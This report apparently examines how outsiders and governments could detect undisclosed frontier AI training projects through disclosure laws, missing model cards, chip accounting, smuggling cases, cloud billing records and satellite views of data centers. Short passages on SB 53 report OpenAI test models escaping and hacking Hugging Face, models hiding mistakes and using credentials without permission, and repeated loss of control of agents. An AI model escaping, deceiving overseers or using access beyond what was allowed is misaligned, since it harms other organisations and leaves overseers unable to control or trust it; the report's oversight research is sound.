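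A company must publish this report only when it releases a model to a third party, so it can use a model internally without publishing the report. It can also give outside testers access without publishing it, because the law does not count access for evaluation or development as a release.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Under the default schedule, a summary might not have been due in the 42 days between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of its system card. The office must limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore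 can't check whether a company has filed one.

Incident reports are confidential too, and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. From 2027 the office will publish yearly totals with the companies' names removed.

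In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover some incidents that the law now misses, but it would not require a company to announce that a training run exists.

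Voluntary disclosure has not filled that gap. In September OpenAI described six incidents from the previous year and introduced a procedure for reporting such cases faster, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of every incident. The complaint is only one side's account, and the two figures may cover different kinds of events.

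### New York's list of developers

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and then negotiated amendments with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million.

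The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and almost the same definition of an incident, but it gives developers 72 hours to report one rather than California's 15 days. It also adds a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. Because the requirement covers development, a company can't avoid filing by keeping its model in-house.

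However, the statement covers the company, not its models or chips. It lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. That list will show which large companies work on frontier models in New York, but most of them are probably easy to guess without it.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. It lets officials add reporting requirements by regulation, so they could ask for more than names and addresses without a new law.

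### China and the US federal government

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to register and undergo a security assessment if their public service could influence opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that trains models for its own use need not appear on the lists.

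President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a broader US federal rule. It required companies to report current or planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at full rated speed. A group with 10,000 chips, kind (c), could have stayed below the cluster threshold, though not necessarily the training threshold. The Trump administration later rescinded the order (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

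An executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a license in practice, because officials have used export controls to make a company withdraw its models. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The public learns almost nothing from the framework, although officials may learn a good deal about models that are nearly ready for sale.

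### Thresholds that lose their grip

Both American states exempt smaller companies from most duties, and their penalty clauses for incident reports apply only to large developers. A low-revenue start-up that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to report incidents, but it would face no penalty under those clauses if it didn't.

Progress in training methods weakens the fixed limits further. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the rate Parshall uses for current conditions, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 would need only about 10²⁵ in early 2027. That would put it below the American thresholds and close to the European one. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the AI Office generally treats a model that can produce language, images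 or video as general-purpose. Crossing this lower threshold does not trigger the two-week notice.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a model is above a threshold, because companies often keep their training totals private. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and one of the criteria is whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

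### Finding a missing document

An outsider can sometimes detect a breach without seeing any confidential filing. In this method, detection by omission, the outsider takes a model that a company has publicly released, finds the law or promise that specifies what the company must publish with it, looks for that document and asks the company about anything missing. The Oxford group that lists overdue clinical trials uses much the same method.

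Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the report on how a company built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn compared the release with three sets of promises. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made related commitments under a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published the card a week later.

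Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after the model's release, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that the company called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. PauseAI campaigns against the rapid development of AI, but its date is consistent with the three-week delay reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

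*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* describes an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But the article, relaying reporting by TIME, says the institute received the model only after its release. Nobody disputed that the model card was late. It was less clear whether a "preview" counted as the release that Google's promises covered, and the lawmakers asked the company to use the date the public first gets access.

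A company can also deny that a rule applies to its model. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did outperform GPT-4.1 on many tests, but the company was deciding for itself what its promise covered.

Such comparisons matter legally under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its public dashboard, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

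The Midas Project based its accusation on a comparison of two OpenAI documents. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage, and the Midas Project found no sign that the company had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

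This was a public accusation, not a lawsuit, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53's reporting rules. It came at most five days after the release and does not prove a breach.

The group made a second accusation in September that depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had promised in a new framework to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to its older framework, under which it had assessed the models. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

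The tiers are missing from the cards, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned them privately. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

In all these cases, the company had already announced the model. Detection by omission quickly finds missing information about a known project, but it can't find a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, because there is no release date to start from.

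### Proposals for a public registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep national registries of frontier models. Developers would report each model's design and size, and the data and computing power used to train it. Governments would enforce this mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a backup. That would give developers a reason to file, much as *Nature*'s rule gave He Jiankui one, but only if they want customers. The registries are meant chiefly to inform governments, and the proposal includes protection for sensitive information.

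The EU's list of models and New York's list of developers could be a starting point for more public disclosure. Neither law requires the public list to include the date training started, the total FLOP or the date of first internal use.

Companies can object that publishing these details would give away trade secrets. Competitors could use a start date and a FLOP total to estimate when to expect a product and how much its developer had invested. A registry could reduce the damage by publishing broad ranges, or by showing entries to officials at once and to the public some months later, though outsiders would then have to wait that much longer to notice anything. SB 53 instead lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years.

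The security objection is more serious for some details than for others. Publishing where an unreleased model is stored could help a thief or a hostile government, but few people would be surprised to learn that a well-known company is training another large model. California's legislature found that releasing information from incident reports and internal-risk assessments could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to keep the technical contents confidential, but a weak reason to hide whether a company has filed.

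Cost should be a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI projects around 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so there should be few entries, and New York already plans to divide its administrative expenses among the large developers. Checking the entries would cost more than collecting them, because officials would need records of chip use to confirm a FLOP total. Developers may also have to file with several governments that have different forms and deadlines. According to the law firm's summary of the RAISE Act, New York's rules are in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal standard.

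### Which projects would appear in the filings

Filing rules work best for a company that wants to sell its model legally, because it has to publish documents at release that a customer, a rival or a watchdog can check within days. While the model remains internal, which is kind (a), California's officials may learn of the risks from a confidential summary and the Commission may receive an early notice, but the public gets neither document. If the company never releases the model, the public may never learn of it from filings.

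If a company trains a model on rented computers without reporting it, kind (b), and later puts the model on sale, the Commission can check whether it received the notice that was due months earlier. A missing notice can help the Commission punish the company, but by then the model has already been trained.

A filing has almost no chance of revealing a group with smuggled chips, kind (c), because someone who has broken export law to get the chips is unlikely to report a FLOP total. The chance is no better for a secret state project, kind (d). New York's act applies only to nongovernmental persons and organizations, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and a foreign government can ignore both laws.

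Officials could learn more from a missing notice by comparing the filings with cloud companies' records. If these companies told the Commission which customers had used enough computing power to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could ask any that had not filed a notice what the computation was for.

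## Following purchases of chips and rented computing power

Someone hiding a project can leave every government form blank but still has to get equipment from sellers, who keep their own records. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons program in the 1990s by comparing how much bacterial growth medium the country had imported with how much its hospitals could use.

### Iraq's 39 tons of growth medium

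After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up any biological weapons, and inspectors from a Special Commission, UNSCOM, checked whether it had. Iraq at first denied ever having had an offensive program. From May 1992 it admitted only to a little defensive research by ten people.

In the autumn of 1994, UNSCOM reviewed what it had learned from inspections, other governments and talks with Iraq, and tried to tally the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. According to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists, a state import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg of medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium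 for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kg before the rest expired, which left about 38,000 kg with no medical explanation.

Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. But the medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, while hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils quickly once opened. The agency had also bought types suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum instead of the types hospitals use most. A mistake about the quantity would not explain the drums or the choice of types. Such details matter because an odd purchase can have an innocent purpose, as did the aluminum tubes that American officials took for nuclear equipment before the 2003 Iraq war.

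The Middle East Policy Council describes the discovery of these imports as the first breakthrough. Iraq denied having tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, but the company it had approached confirmed the attempt to UNSCOM. The import agency had also bought a spray dryer that could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometers, a size suited to spreading germs through the air but not to the pesticides Iraq said it was making.

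UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government in February 1995. On July 1, Iraq admitted it had run an offensive program from April 1986 to September 1990, but it still denied putting the germs and toxins into weapons. It dropped that denial in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen its military industry, left the country.

The inspectors drew up their balance about six years after the imports and four years after the date Iraq gave for the end of the program, and they never completed it. UNSCOM suspected Iraq of adjusting its production figures to make it appear that the missing medium had been used. According to the United Nations, the commission was still waiting in 1999 for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases.

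### The same balance for AI chips

The inspectors' method was a subtraction:

unexplained units = units made or imported − units located or used up

Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to try this with AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use the figures below, which cover chips sold through the end of 2025. They call the units chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents.

| Line in the balance | H100-equivalents |
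|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 million |
| Attributed to other buyers | 3.36 million |

Epoch AI cannot see most chip sales directly, so it estimates total sales and divides them among buyers using financial disclosures, capital spending and analysts' research, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the total.

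Tracing a chip to its owner does not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 percent for the share of AI computing capacity at known sites is out of date. Epoch AI put the share at 26 percent for the end of March 2026, when it had located 5.2 million H100-equivalents. By December 3, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database covered 46 percent of the capacity in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. By the central estimate, more than half of that capacity is at sites the database doesn't include.

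Most of the missing chips are probably not secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies as the most important of the "other" buyers, and the largest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centers. Government-supported projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Ordinary businesses and national laboratories also buy chips. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China are mostly Huawei models or models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with export rules. Epoch AI has not divided them among individual companies, but their owners are not necessarily hard to find.

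Chips in transit also make it harder to account for every chip. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be in use for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, which implies average sales of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a month. A one-month delay would therefore leave about as many chips unaccounted for as the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain after further tracing.

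The balance also has a large margin of error. For Google's own chips alone, Epoch AI's range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that 1.4 million gap would be enough for fourteen state projects of kind (d). Rough figures were good enough to expose Iraq's surplus because it had imported about 195 times what its hospitals used in a year. But an outsider can't find a project with 100,000 H100s by subtraction, because it would account for only half a percent of the world's stock, and one with 10,000 would account for a twentieth of a percent.

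Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The Chinese share is nearly twice the share that Chinese companies own. This gap does not measure smuggling, because the first estimate is based on where chips are and the second on who bought them, and they cover different periods.

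Manufacturers could account for chips far more accurately by using their own invoices and serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. But investigators would still have to search for the millions of chips already sold.

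### How smuggled chips have come to light

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). If Epoch AI's ownership figures count all of these under "other" buyers, the smuggled chips make up about a fifth of that category.

Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips starts from indictments and press reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based that assumption partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the assumed share isn't independent evidence of how often smugglers are caught.

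**Megaspeed's imports compared with an on-site count.** Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia cataloged the equipment at the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The difference is 50,000 processors, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If a single operator has them all, it has enough for a project of kind (d).

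This applies the Iraqi method to one buyer, and it works much better than the worldwide balance because the gap is more than a third of the total. It doesn't show where the missing chips went. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading the investigation and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The official confirmation came in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company and well after Bloomberg reported on the missing processors.

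C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials. These records named the final user, which import records often do not. The buyers apparently had little reason to hide the purchases, because selling such chips within China is not a crime.

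Even at full speed, 56 H100s would take 57 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Using trade data, C4ADS found somewhat more, 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, the price of H100s in two of Epoch AI's cases, that would buy about 540 chips. C4ADS considers its totals an underestimate because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. An institution that buys through secret military contracts would not appear in these records.

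In the largest prosecution, the suspects allegedly falsified the count. Federal agents arrested Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, on March 19, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors charged him and two others, but not the company. They allege that the three sent American-made servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where they were put into unmarked boxes bound for China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported. Epoch AI puts the servers sold to an intermediary at $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025.

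One sign of trouble was a mismatch like the one in Iraq. The intermediary could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying, according to a passage from prosecutors that Epoch AI quotes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the allegation that the suspects filled the intermediary's warehouses with rows of replica servers that didn't work, so anyone who came to check would have seen servers there. Before a visit by the Commerce Department in December 2025, two men allegedly put serial-number labels on the replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed them, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Inspectors could detect such replicas by switching on a random sample of the machines instead of only reading the labels.

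Singapore has pursued a smaller case as fraud, charging four companies with false representation over Dell and Supermicro servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, the director of a local firm, over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight AI chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips, not far below the size of a project of kind (c). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that one company under scrutiny has announced an audit of all its restricted chips.

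Resellers in China are easier to find than their customers because they have to advertise. Reporters have spoken to dozens of them, and the Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion between April and July 2025. Epoch AI describes a broker whose $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, but it still lists those chips among the ones allegedly diverted. A buyer who imports chips without a broker would be much harder for a reporter to find.

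### What a cloud company knows about its customers

A developer can rent chips instead of buying any. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company in its ownership figures. Outsiders can therefore know who owns a chip and where it is without knowing who is using it or for what.

The cloud company knows more, because to bill a customer it has to record who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. From those records, it can calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed, without looking at any of the customer's data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for the 8-bit numbers that most frontier training uses, twice the speed that Parshall assumes. At the top speed, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.4 million chip-hours, so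 a customer who has rented fewer cannot have crossed it on that company's H100s.

Passing the threshold proves little, though. A business that rents 160 H100s around the clock uses 1.4 million chip-hours in a year, and it may only be running a chatbot. A cloud company would do better to look for customers with thousands of connected chips working at once. Even then, it would need to see how the power draw changes over time, or have access to the software, to tell training from everyday use. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between training and everyday use in 2025, if research counts as training. If a customer uses several cloud companies, each sees only part of the total.

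American export controls require little checking of customers who rent chips. According to Epoch AI's summary, Chinese customers may generally rent chips in data centers outside China, subject to restrictions on the end use and a check against sanctions lists. This check stops customers who are on a list, but it does not identify the people behind a newly founded company with no record.

Anti-money-laundering rules already require banks to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, which investigators could compare with customs data. They cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100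 million. They also suggest watching for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need, much as UNSCOM did with growth medium.

Cloud companies could have the same duty to identify customers and report unusual ones. Only two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it. A report would come at the start of a training run, while officials could still ask what the run was for. Deciding what counts as unusual is harder. The chips for a project of kind (c) would cost about $250 million at the prices in Epoch AI's cases, and possibly twice that on the black market. In most industries a bank would notice such a payment at once, but OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The bank or cloud company would therefore have to ask whether this customer has a plausible use for so many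 chips. Front companies make that difficult to judge, and Wasil and colleagues name them as a way to evade the method.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about major contracts and risks in their annual reports and prospectuses. A cloud company's report can reveal a large customer that prefers not to discuss its computing. Executives face penalties for misleading investors, which gives them a reason to be accurate whatever they think of AI rules.

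Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) shows that outsiders can estimate an AI company's computing power by combining financial filings with other sources. It estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This estimate was easier to make because OpenAI had disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is much wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

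These totals are too coarse to reveal a single training run. At the speed Parshall uses, OpenAI's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 hours if they did nothing else. A developer could use that much computing to train an unannounced model without visibly changing a yearly total. Contracts don't help much either, because they seldom link a customer to a building. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given data center is often secret.

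The five developers that Epoch AI identifies as leading together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 30 percent of the world's stock. The rest went to thousands of other uses, and a company that rents a few thousand chips may be too small a customer to appear in any annual report.

### How the four kinds of project would fare

Purchase records are nearly useless for detecting kind (a), an unannounced model at a known company, because invoices don't specify which model the buyer will train.

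Following purchases of computing power could work well against kind (b), training on rented chips that a company fails to report. The cloud company has evidence of the run from the day it starts. But it has no duty to report that evidence, and there is no way to add up one customer's use across several clouds. Until that changes, the evidence will mostly stay with the cloud companies.

This channel has its best record of discoveries with kind (c), the private cluster of smuggled or untraced chips. A group that needs 10,000 restricted chips has to deal with sellers, shippers and brokers, any of whom may come under investigation for some other sale. Once investigators catch a supplier, they can also find earlier customers in its books. But the cases so far have moved slowly. About ten months passed between the last shipments to China specified in the Supermicro indictment and the first arrests,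 though officials had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary well before the charges became public. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in half that time. Arresting a smuggler also doesn't lead investigators straight to the chips, which may be in another country under another company's name. A group that bought its chips legally and second-hand might attract no investigation.

A state project of kind (d) would leave evidence if the government had to buy its chips abroad, since 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.5 billion before any black-market premium. China would not have to, because its companies already own 1.12 million H100-equivalents, either bought lawfully or made by Huawei. The government could take over 100,000 of these, about 9 percent, without importing any more. Foreign customs data would not change, and Epoch AI's balance would still list the chips under their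 old owners.

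## Finding data centers through permits, power use and satellite images

A government that takes over chips already in its country leaves no purchase to trace, but it still has to house, power and cool them. At a large site, much of the equipment for this is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced a public directory of 13 such sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites there and abroad, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment.

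### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a lead from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, they first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They searched satellite images of Madison County until they spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

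From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Researchers check for cooling units (boxes with fans on top), rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained image analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's directory. Free images with a resolution of ten meters can show land clearing, but counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

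Permits provide details that satellite images don't show. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and applications often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Permits describe plans, which can change, and some local governments don't post permits online.

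The researchers then estimate power from cooling. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity, and from there:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To get the peak power of the whole site, the researchers multiply the result by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The last step goes from power to chips:

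number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × about 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of each server and the equipment that connects the servers. Since the chips are indoors, the researchers usually infer their type from what the site's owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

### Colossus 2, from chillers to chips

xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test because the company later published its own figures. On August 22, 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, enough to cool about 200 MW, and estimated that this would support roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also arrives at 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW per chiller.

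In a filing for investors, the company put its first cluster at about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW. Epoch AI assumes the 210 MW covers only the servers and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 MW. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster had 278,000 H100-equivalents. The power estimate based on the chillers was therefore 16 percent too low, though xAI may have installed more cooling after the September image.

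SemiAnalysis matched the chip count exactly, but this may be partly luck, since 200 MW would support only about 92,000 such chips by Epoch AI's conversion. Epoch AI already had the figure of 110,000, which it based partly on Elon Musk's tweets, according to its earlier notes quoted by 404 Media. The result was similar at a later stage of construction in June 2026, when the visible cooling suggested about 850 MW of computing equipment, 10 percent below the 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing.

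Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 MW, that means a range from about 143 to 280 MW. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures the researchers had. But they had tuned the model on those same figures, so it may be less accurate at new sites. With product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

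Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was implausibly high for its size. Checking the estimate against a permit can catch such mistakes. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

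### Ajman: an announcement ahead of the building

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with a company's announcements about it. On October 15, 2024, Khazna Data Centers said it had broken ground there on a 100 MW data center and expected it to be running by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the previous day confirms that work had begun. Another from May 3, more than five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards, but an analyst could not have determined from that image that a data center would be built there.

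On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion on August 22. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In its April press release, it also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better than the original date.

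Images have also undercut a claim about Colossus 2's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 MW of cooling, about a third of what it would need for a gigawatt.

Both errors were exaggerations, whereas the operator of a secret project would want its site to seem smaller or go unnoticed. An image can correct either kind of error if the analyst knows where to look, as was possible here because Khazna had announced its site and Colossus 2 was widely known. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because many of the buildings look too generic.

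### The unpermitted turbines in Memphis

xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, went up very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), work began on April 24, 2024, with a road beside a former Electrolux building, and by September 2 the site held 100,000 H100-equivalents. That took 131 days. A watcher looking for cleared land would have had little to see, and one who bought a detailed image every six months could have missed the whole conversion.

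The local utility could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, which need air permits. Gas Outlook reports that xAI installed 35 turbines without permits and applied in January 2025 to keep 15 of them permanently, but the Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. By either account, at least 20 of the 35 had no permit.

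The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, exposed the extra turbines by commissioning a flight over the site. One photograph from the plane is dated March 31, 2025, about seven months after Colossus 1 started up. Anyone could count the turbines in the photographs and compare the total with the permit records. The photographs didn't show whether the turbines were running, but thermal images showed that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat.

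According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, an attorney at the law center said the group had hoped the health department would step in, but that it never did. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15. An image from October 19 shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists' study takes this as evidence that xAI was complying with its permit, which is fair for that site. But by then xAI was putting up turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a count limited to Memphis would have missed them. In 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over 27 turbines there that it says have no air permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

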